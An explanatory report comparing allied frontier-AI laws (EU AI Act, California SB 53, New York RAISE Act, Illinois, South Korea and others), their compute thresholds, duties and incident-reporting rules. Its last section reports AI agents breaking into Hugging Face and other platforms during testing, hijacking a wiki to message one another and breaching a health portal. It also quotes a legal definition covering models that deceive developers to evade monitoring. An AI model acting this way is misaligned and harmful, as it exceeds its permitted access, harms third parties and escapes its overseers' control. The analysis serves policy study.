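# Regulatory divergence among allies as a source of AI safety gaps

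## When does a difference between allied laws become a safety gap?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the largest ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies make them, people in nearly every country use them, and national and regional governments regulate them. Since 2024, some allied governments have passed laws that are broadly similar but differ in their details.

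Regulatory divergence is a difference between jurisdictions in what a rule covers, what it requires or how officials enforce it. It is common, and countries with different speed limits and food labels mostly get along. The concern with frontier AI is a safety gap, in which two or more sets of rules fit together so badly that no authority has both the legal power and the practical ability to address a serious risk. One authority may have the legal power but lack engineers, information or leverage over a foreign company, while another may have excellent engineers but no legal power to act.

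### The allies and their rules

The governments in question are the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and its states, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. No single alliance includes them all, and governments treat different countries as allies for different purposes. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, UK ministers proposed rules on AI cyber incidents in October 2026 that would restrict information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes (an intelligence-sharing alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Japan and South Korea are in none of these groups.

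Their main instruments for frontier AI run from a detailed statute to nothing binding:

- The EU has the AI Act of 2024, a binding law. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply where there is "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable ones.
- The US has no federal statute. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.
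- California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have each passed binding laws for frontier developers.
- South Korea has a binding AI Basic Act, as the AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation* records.
- Japan has an AI Promotion Act, which the handbook classes as soft law: it states aims and expectations without penalties behind them.
- The UK has no statute for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with the developers' voluntary cooperation.
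- Canada has no binding law either, since the bill that would have created one died in Parliament.
- Australia considered an economy-wide AI Act and in December 2025 opted for a National AI Plan, according to the University of Zurich's guide to AI policy. It also has a voluntary safety standard.

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six American state bills, one European code and two voluntary schemes. All nine contained the same four duties: to keep a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. They differed in which companies, models, risks and sizes of catastrophe they covered. Fritz and Giardini, who coded 70 requirements from 11 AI rulebooks around the world, similarly found that governments endorsing the same broad principles rank them differently and choose different requirements to carry them out. Even where governments choose the same requirement, the details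 differ.

A more basic difference is whether a rule is legally binding, which the word "regulation" can obscure. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws, notes that the UK published a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" that contains no legally binding requirements. People who mistake voluntary guidance for law may believe they have protection that they lack.

### The vocabulary

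A few more terms come from trade and financial law. The examples of divergence and extraterritorial reach are real, and the others are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory divergence | A difference in what a rule covers, what it requires or how officials enforce it | New York's RAISE Act sets 72 hours for incident reports; California's SB 53 varies the deadline with severity. |
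| Regulatory arbitrage | Arranging an activity so that it falls under the less demanding of two or more rules | A developer moves its riskiest experiments to a country that requires no audit. |
| Extraterritorial reach | The application of a law to firms or conduct outside the territory of the state that made it | A proposed UK clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. |
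| Minimum harmonisation | A common standard that every jurisdiction must meet and any may exceed | Allies agree on incident reports within 72 hours, and South Korea chooses to demand them within 24. |
| Maximum harmonisation | A common standard that no jurisdiction may fall below or exceed | Allies agree on 72 hours, and South Korea may not ask for 24. |
| Equivalence (in US swaps law, "substituted compliance") | One jurisdiction's decision to accept compliance with another's rules in place of its own | The EU accepts a safety framework that a developer wrote for California. |
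| Reciprocity | An arrangement by which other jurisdictions apply one jurisdiction's measure to the firms they supervise | Canada bans a model, and Japan tells the cloud companies it supervises to stop serving it. |

The UK clause is part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. If an energy company or a data centre uses a model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). Ministers could then inspect the company, test its models and impose sanctions if it refused. The House of Commons was still considering amendments on 24 November 2026 (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). The clause would give ministers these legal powers, but it cannot ensure that they could enforce them against a company in San Francisco.

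United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares arbitrage to the old practice of merchants landing their cargo a little way down the coast, out of reach of the king's tax collectors. As a remedy, it proposes equivalence in both directions, usually called mutual recognition, so that a system certified under a trusted standard in one country would count as certified in the others.

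A draft US federal bill of June 2026 resembles maximum harmonisation. It would turn the approach of California, New York and Illinois into one national framework and override other state law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

### Gap, overlap and conflict

Differences between allied laws can create a gap, where no authority can act; an overlap, where several authorities demand much the same thing; or a conflict, where a company cannot obey one law without breaking another.

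Suppose two friendly countries, Northland and Southland, each write a sensible law. Northland wants to protect its public, so its law covers every model on sale in Northland, wherever the training took place. Southland prefers to regulate at the source, where inspectors can walk into the data centre. Its law covers every model that a developer trains on Southland soil, wherever the model goes on sale. Neither drafter has made a mistake, and yet the two laws combine like this:

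| | On sale only in Northland | On sale only in Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Training in Northland | Northland's law applies | No law applies (gap) |
| Training in Southland | Both laws apply (overlap) | Southland's law applies |

If a developer trains a model in Northland and sells it in Southland, neither country's law covers the model, even though both countries regulate frontier AI. Northland's law applies to models sold there, while Southland's applies to models trained there. Either rule would cover the model if both countries adopted it. The developer may not have planned to avoid regulation, and may simply have its computers in one country and its customers in the other.

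If Northland requires developers to publish their safety tests in full, and Southland forbids it because the results would help attackers, a company that trains in Southland and sells in Northland cannot obey both laws. A similar conflict could have arisen in 2026. CSIS reports that on 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. If the UK clause had been law while that directive was in force, British officials could have demanded to test a model that the company was not allowed to show them.

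Only a gap is directly a safety problem. Overlap mostly costs money, though it can do some harm in an emergency. Fritz and Giardini give the example of governments adding AI incident reports to those that cybersecurity and data protection laws already require, so that a company has to write several reports for each market when it should be fixing the fault. When laws conflict, a company must leave one of the markets or break one of the laws, and breaking the one that contains the safety duty may create a gap.

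A legal difference may also create no safety gap in practice. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as global companies did with the EU's data protection law. That seems plausible for duties that a company can perform once for all countries, such as publishing a safety framework. It helps less when the stricter law gives a regulator powers. A developer can choose to send Southland's regulator its test results, and can stop whenever it likes, but it cannot give that regulator the authority to block a release.

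### Why the laws count computing operations

Northland's and Southland's laws differed in where they applied. Real laws also differ in which models they consider powerful enough to regulate, and many set that threshold by the amount of computing used in training.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs improve. All of that is arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of it, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of steps in the whole run. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. (CSIS's comparison mixes up the two.)

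Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week (604,800 seconds). To reach 10^25 operations, one of the thresholds lawmakers have chosen, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. In practice it would need more, because chips rarely run at full speed.

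The other method estimates the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Lawmakers have used legal thresholds of both 10^25 and 10^26, and this model would be above the first and below the second. *Training compute thresholds: key considerations for the EU AI Act*, an outside study on the Act, sets out the strengths and limits of both methods of counting and discusses the need for a standard one.

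Heim and Koessler argue for counting the operations used to train a model, its training compute, because the count is linked to the real concern, which is what the model can do. Scaling laws describe the observed pattern that more training compute goes with fewer errors. Fewer errors tend to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities with greater potential for harm. Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and the cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, the duties fall on companies that can afford them. Heim and Koessler wanted compute used only as a first filter, with tests of the model itself deciding which precautions follow.

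Even so, the European Commission concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Laws can also differ on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other work after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. They would exclude the compute used for that work from the total, partly because it is usually small, but the AI Act's recitals include it. Two laws with the same compute threshold could therefore cover different models.

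Developers have since found that a model does better when it computes for longer on each answer, which engineers call inference scaling. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design but only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference by computing more when it answers. This weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that a developer can hardly stay under a training-compute threshold without building a weaker model. Ansari examined the thresholds in the EU, in a US order that has since lapsed and in the UK's non-statutory code, and found no duty tied to inference in any of them. This gap may be serious, but divergence did not cause it, and harmonising the three sets of rules as they stand would not close it, because all of them leave inference out.

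### Why allies in particular

Safety gaps can open between any two countries, but they matter more between allies because allies share developers, cloud services and customers. A model that one ally makes or tests is therefore soon used in the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Most allied governments are thus making rules, or declining to make them, for companies based in other countries. When many applications depend on one model, a fault in it can affect all of them, including those used in hospitals and banks.

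Britain is the clearest example. Smith notes that it has no general-purpose model developer of its own. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise. But AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, which the report says cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

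Dependence also makes governments reluctant to legislate. The UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December 2026 that a frontier AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and could leave Britain without access to the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). South Korea and three American states have passed binding AI laws, so his first claim is wrong if taken literally. But the fear of losing access still shapes policy. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government plans to seek common standards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies before turning to a law of its own.

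Bengio and colleagues describe a general problem in which developers build a system in one jurisdiction, customers use it in another, and the harm may fall on a country that had no part in building or training it. Without strong coordination, they write, countries will find it harder to deal with the harmful effects of one country's choices on others, firms that relocate to avoid stricter rules, large differences in governments' capacity to regulate, and incompatible national standards that split markets or make safety measures less effective. A company can also engage in regulatory arbitrage without moving its headquarters, by changing only where it trains, tests or releases a model.

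The passage is limited evidence because it names the problems without measuring them and mentions no company that has moved. The United Nations University essay is no firmer, saying that developers "might" shift their work to places with fewer restrictions. Bengio and colleagues also list the costs of coordination, including lost sovereignty and less room to experiment, and leave open whether and where countries need it. In February 2026, they judged it too early to assess in detail how the European, South Korean and Californian laws would affect actual risks.

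## Which models does each allied law cover, and what must their developers do?

CSIS compared nine frameworks and concluded that they agree on how to govern a frontier model but disagree on what to govern. The disagreement matters more for safety gaps, because similar duties don't help if none of the laws covers a model.

In December 2026, only the EU, South Korea and California have binding frontier rules in force. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). Illinois's law starts on the same day, but its heaviest duties follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The other allies rely mostly on companies' cooperation.

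| Jurisdiction | Models under the strictest duties | Main duties of their developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | Above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California (SB 53) | Above 10^26, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
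| New York (RAISE Act) | Same as California | Publish and follow a framework, summarise risk assessments, file a disclosure statement | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Same as California | California's duties, a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | Starts January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| US federal government | No legal threshold | None; developers may offer early access | Executive order of June 2026 |
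| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | At least 10^26, with further conditions | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for incidents, report the results to the ministry | In force since January 2026 |
| Japan (AI Promotion Act) | No threshold | Cooperate with government policy, without penalties | In force since 2025 |
| UK | No threshold | None; AISI tests models by agreement | No statute |
| Canada | No threshold | None; a voluntary code exists | No statute |
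| Australia | No threshold | None; a voluntary standard exists | No statute |

### Where the thresholds are

The EU has two thresholds. The lower one identifies general-purpose models, which the AI Act describes as showing "significant generality" and being able to do many distinct tasks. Developers can't easily measure that, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a number. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A model trained with fewer operations also qualifies if its abilities are unusually broad, but one trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech does not.

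Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer may try to rebut this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

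The American states set their threshold ten times higher and added a test of company size. California's SB 53 has two tiers and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Under the statute, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" with a few basic duties. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" with many more duties. CSIS incorrectly describes the law as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, from January 2027.

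New York had planned a different test, based on more than $100 million in computing costs as well as 10^26 operations. Lawmakers replaced it with California's test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois also uses California's figures.

A company's revenue shows whether it can afford compliance staff, but is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A start-up could raise billions from investors and train one of the most capable models in the world despite having had modest revenue the year before. California's lawmakers acknowledged in the statute's findings that models made by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

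California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate models. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) records that lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covers. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the Legislature each year. If a developer built a dangerous model with only 5 × 10^24 operations, the European Commission could issue a decision putting it under the strictest EU duties, while California would have to pass a new law.

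South Korea's implementing decree also sets its threshold at 10^26. It adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights, so a model can exceed the threshold and still not be subject to the duties. The decree has no revenue test for these duties.

The US federal government sets no threshold for which models are covered, because its June 2026 executive order places no duty on developers. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says the voluntary access period is up to 30 days before release. It also argues that the order and the government's use of export controls that month amount in practice to a licensing system. CSIS reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to early testing by the Center for AI Standards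 and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body.

The laws also count computing differently. The three state laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. The Commission asks developers to count, as a general rule, all computing that contributed to the model's abilities. This includes generating artificial training data that isn't public, even data the developer discards. The Commission excludes safety testing, failed experiments and, in distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), the computing used to train the stronger model.

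Because one threshold is 10^25 and the others are 10^26, the counting rules rarely determine which law applies. They would matter much more if allies agreed on a single threshold.

### Which harms count

All three state laws define catastrophic risk in the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The 50-person threshold includes serious injuries, although CSIS describes it as a number of deaths. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

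This definition leaves out some very large harms. If 1,000 fraudsters each use a model to steal $2 million, the victims lose $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. If a model's trading errors reduce the value of shares by $5 billion, the loss doesn't count, because the laws exclude falls in the value of equity. They also exclude the risk from information a model gives out if people could already find much the same information elsewhere.

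The EU definition of systemic risk has no casualty figure. The risk must come from the most advanced abilities, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. CSIS notes that the EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the Act, adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights to the dangers in the American laws. A model that deceived millions of voters would fit the EU definition even if it injured nobody and damaged no property.

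The European list is longer but not necessarily safer. The American definition is easier to apply, and it focuses developers on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European list also includes these, so the two sides agree on the risks most likely to kill large numbers of people.

The laws differ most clearly on manipulation. EU law requires a developer that sells a model in both the EU and the United States to assess manipulation, and Americans benefit from any safeguard the developer builds into the model for everyone. None of the three state laws requires that assessment from a developer that sells only in the United States.

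### Safety frameworks and the Code of Practice

The main duty of a large developer in the American states is to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides when a model's abilities have become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days.

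The laws legally bind a company to the promises in its framework but let the company choose what those promises are. A company that sets a high bar for calling a model dangerous can therefore comply fully while taking few precautions.

Wilson Sonsini (2026) says that Illinois largely modelled its law on those of California and New York. Small differences remain. California's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement naming the company's main owners and contacts for officials.

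Lawyers disagree about how much such differences matter. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws substantially harmonised and sees them as a de facto national standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe an emerging patchwork in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's description is more accurate about which models the laws cover.

In the EU, the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific measures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories send the European Commission a safety and security framework and a report on each model.

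Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. A company that signs can show compliance by following the Code, and the Commission focuses on checking whether it does. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way, such as by analysing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. If a company rejects some chapters, it loses the benefits of signing for those chapters only.

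Most of the largest Western developers signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported. For frontier safety, Meta's refusal matters more than xAI's partial signature, because xAI accepted the chapter that deals with dangerous models.

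### Audits and whistleblowers

Only Illinois among these jurisdictions requires independent audits by statute. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

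In an audit of this kind, the auditor confirms that a company complies with its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. The auditor does not test the model. An honest auditor could therefore approve a company that followed a weak framework. The audit should still catch a company that publishes an impressive framework and ignores it, which regulators would struggle to discover from public documents.

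California's legislature dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, and New York's removed one from the final text of its bill. Both states now only require large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators.

The EU's Code goes further than California's law on this point because it requires an outside evaluation of the model itself. According to CSIS, a developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. The second exemption could become important if many developers need the same few experts.

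California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. A frontier developer of any size may not silence or punish employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed something alarming while working on data centres would have to rely on general employment law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

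New York cut the whistleblower section from the final text of its law, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. The EU's Code contains little about whistleblowers, but the EU's general whistleblowing directive applies to the AI Act.

The agreement on duties can look stronger than it is. Most of CSIS's nine frameworks are American state bills, several of which borrow from one another, and California's governor vetoed one of the bills. Another of the nine is a proposal by Anthropic. CSIS attributes the similarity to the same experts, campaigners and companies taking part everywhere. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported the vetoed bill and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU's Code. So the shared duties are not nine independent conclusions about what works, and CSIS considers them the minimum that everyone involved could accept.

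### How many models each threshold covers

In May 2026, CSIS used estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, to count the models above each threshold. It found three above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About 15 more were between 10^25 and 10^26. By these estimates, the European threshold covers about 18 models and the American one covers three.

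The true numbers are probably higher. CSIS's top group includes no models from Anthropic or Google. Yet CSIS reports that Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after the model had reportedly identified thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic may have trained Mythos with fewer than 10^26 operations, but it is at least as likely that outsiders don't know the figure. In June 2025, Epoch AI already listed more than 30 models it believed were above 10^25. CSIS's count is also out of date, because developers have released many more models since May 2026.

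Outsiders have to estimate training compute because developers rarely publish the figures that either counting method needs. If an analyst guesses half the true amount of data, the compute estimate is also halved, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations appears to have used 6 × 10^25. Later reinforcement learning is especially hard for outsiders to observe.

Even developers don't know exactly how much compute they used. The Commission accepts an estimate within 30% of the reported figure, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^25 may have used between 6.3 × 10^25 and 11.7 × 10^25. That whole range is above a threshold of 10^25, but it includes values above and below 10^26, so it is unclear whether a law with that higher threshold applies.

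Regulators should eventually have better figures than researchers do, because developers must give the Commission their estimate to two significant figures when they notify it of a model. The Illinois General Assembly told the state's emergency agency to publish a list of the large developers that file disclosure statements. The list will name companies rather than models, but it will show which developers consider themselves covered.

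### One model under every law

A hypothetical developer has $400 million in annual revenue. It trains a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^25 operations, sells access to it in every allied country and does not plan to train it further.

The EU's strictest duties apply because the model's training compute is six times the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer's revenue makes no difference. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, which is usually before the main training run because companies plan and reserve their computing in advance. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

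The developer could argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but its chances would be poor. It has the burden of proof, and the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The developer can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

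California's law doesn't cover the model, which is at 60% of the state's threshold. New York's and Illinois's laws won't cover it in January either. South Korea's safety duties don't apply, though the developer must tell Korean users that they are dealing with generative AI. Japan expects the developer to cooperate. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States could test the model if the developer agreed. Canada and Australia offer only voluntary guidance.

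This developer's only binding frontier safety duties therefore come from the EU, even if it is an American company with mostly American customers. If it stopped selling the model in the EU, it would have no such duties in any of these jurisdictions. Whether that would be a safety gap depends on how dangerous the model is. By CSIS's count, about 15 models fall between the two thresholds, so this case is not unusual.

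A developer's intentions can affect whether a law covers it. In California and New York, a frontier developer includes someone who has started training a model and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. If our developer had planned from the beginning to exceed that threshold, both laws would treat it as a frontier developer while its model was still at 6 × 10^25. Illinois's law omits the "intends to use" wording and covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model. That might also include an unfinished run, but the text is less clear.

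Now suppose the developer changes its plans in early 2027 and uses another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

In the EU, a developer that trains its own model further must update its documents and risk assessment but stays in the same legal category, because the Commission treats the later training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

In the three states, the company becomes a frontier developer. When it releases the retrained model, it must publish a short transparency report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also require it to follow the whistleblower rules. It still doesn't need a safety framework,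 a published risk assessment or an auditor, because its revenue is below $500 million. Even the duties it does have are weakly enforced, because the civil penalties for breaking the publication and reporting duties apply only to large developers.

The revenue threshold determines our developer's tier in California. An earlier version of the state's bill set the threshold at $100 million, which would have put the developer in the upper tier. South Korea might now be stricter with this developer than California is, because the Korean duties to assess and reduce risk apply regardless of revenue if the model meets the decree's other conditions.

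The result changes again if a different company does the extra training. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here a third is 2 × 10^25 operations, and the extra training uses 5 × 10^25. The state laws count later training together with the original run. On the most natural reading, the second company would become a frontier developer because its model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, while the original developer would stay below the threshold with its own version.

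Finally, suppose the original developer did the extra training itself and earns $550 million in 2027. On 1 January 2028 it becomes a large frontier developer in all three states, although the model hasn't changed. It must then publish a framework and summaries of its risk assessments, and file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. Illinois's audit duty begins 90 days after a developer becomes large, so it would start at the end of March 2028, about a year after the model passed 10^26. A takeover by a company with more than $500 million in revenue could have made it a large developer sooner, because the laws count affiliates' revenue.

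## When something goes wrong, who must be told and who can act?

In early July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.) Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but could not tell whose agents they were. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU, although lawyers still disagree about whether it had to. Australia did not hear until September that another OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal in June.

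### What developers must report, and how fast

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Code of Practice specifies deadlines in days, and the three American states set their own deadlines.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Who receives the report |
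|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or theft of the model | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
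| California; Illinois from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | State emergency agency |
| California; Illinois from January 2027 | Critical safety incident with imminent danger to life | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Meta, as a non-signatory, has only the vaguer standard in the Act to meet.

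These laws differ more in how they define an incident than in their deadlines, although comparisons focus mostly on the deadlines. California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident: (1) someone gains access to or steals a model's weights (its parameters), and death or injury results; (2) a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm; (3) a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results; or (4) a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use similar definitions.

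Suppose an AI agent copies a hospital's patient records and nobody is hurt. Under the EU's Code, that is probably a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days. Under California law, it probably isn't an incident, and the same is true of the theft of a frontier model's weights if the thief hasn't yet used them to hurt anyone. That is a strange result for a law about catastrophic risk, because a warning would be most useful in the days after a theft.

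All of these deadlines run from the moment when the developer finds out, so an incident that the developer misses has no deadline.

None of the rules requires the authority that receives a report to tell an ally. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators with which it has a confidentiality arrangement. SB 53 lets California's officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. Allies without a binding frontier law cannot use one to require reports themselves.

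### What the authorities can do

The Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also impose it on a company that refuses corrective measures or supplies incomplete information. Detailed rules followed on 10 August. They cover the technical means of access to a model, the choice of independent experts to evaluate it, and the company's right to see the file and answer the findings before a fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

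Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can do no more than impose fines. The first claim seems to conflict with Article 93 of the Act, which lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But if the developer refuses, the Commission's remedy is again a fine, so Scannell is close to right that enforcement ends with fines. He also doubted that a restriction would matter if the model remained available online.

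The American penalties are much smaller than the EU's, which can reach $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 53 also gives officials no power to run their own tests on a model. They read what developers send them and would have to obtain any other evidence through a lawsuit.

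Staffing is the EU's weak point. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Agence Europe counts 40 people working on AI safety among the AI Office's 140 staff. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks. The office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who advise on evaluations and can alert it to systemic risks, according to the European Commission. Most of them have full-time jobs elsewhere, mainly at universities.

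Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). By then the Commission could test that view against several incidents.

### What happened in 2026, and who found out when

- Spring: OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to send one another messages, leaving roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In May, OpenAI agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. The public learned of neither until about September.
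- June: An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not know.
- Early July: OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. Fortune (2026) dates the attack. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 700 agents had joined in. A machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds that they breached four other platforms.
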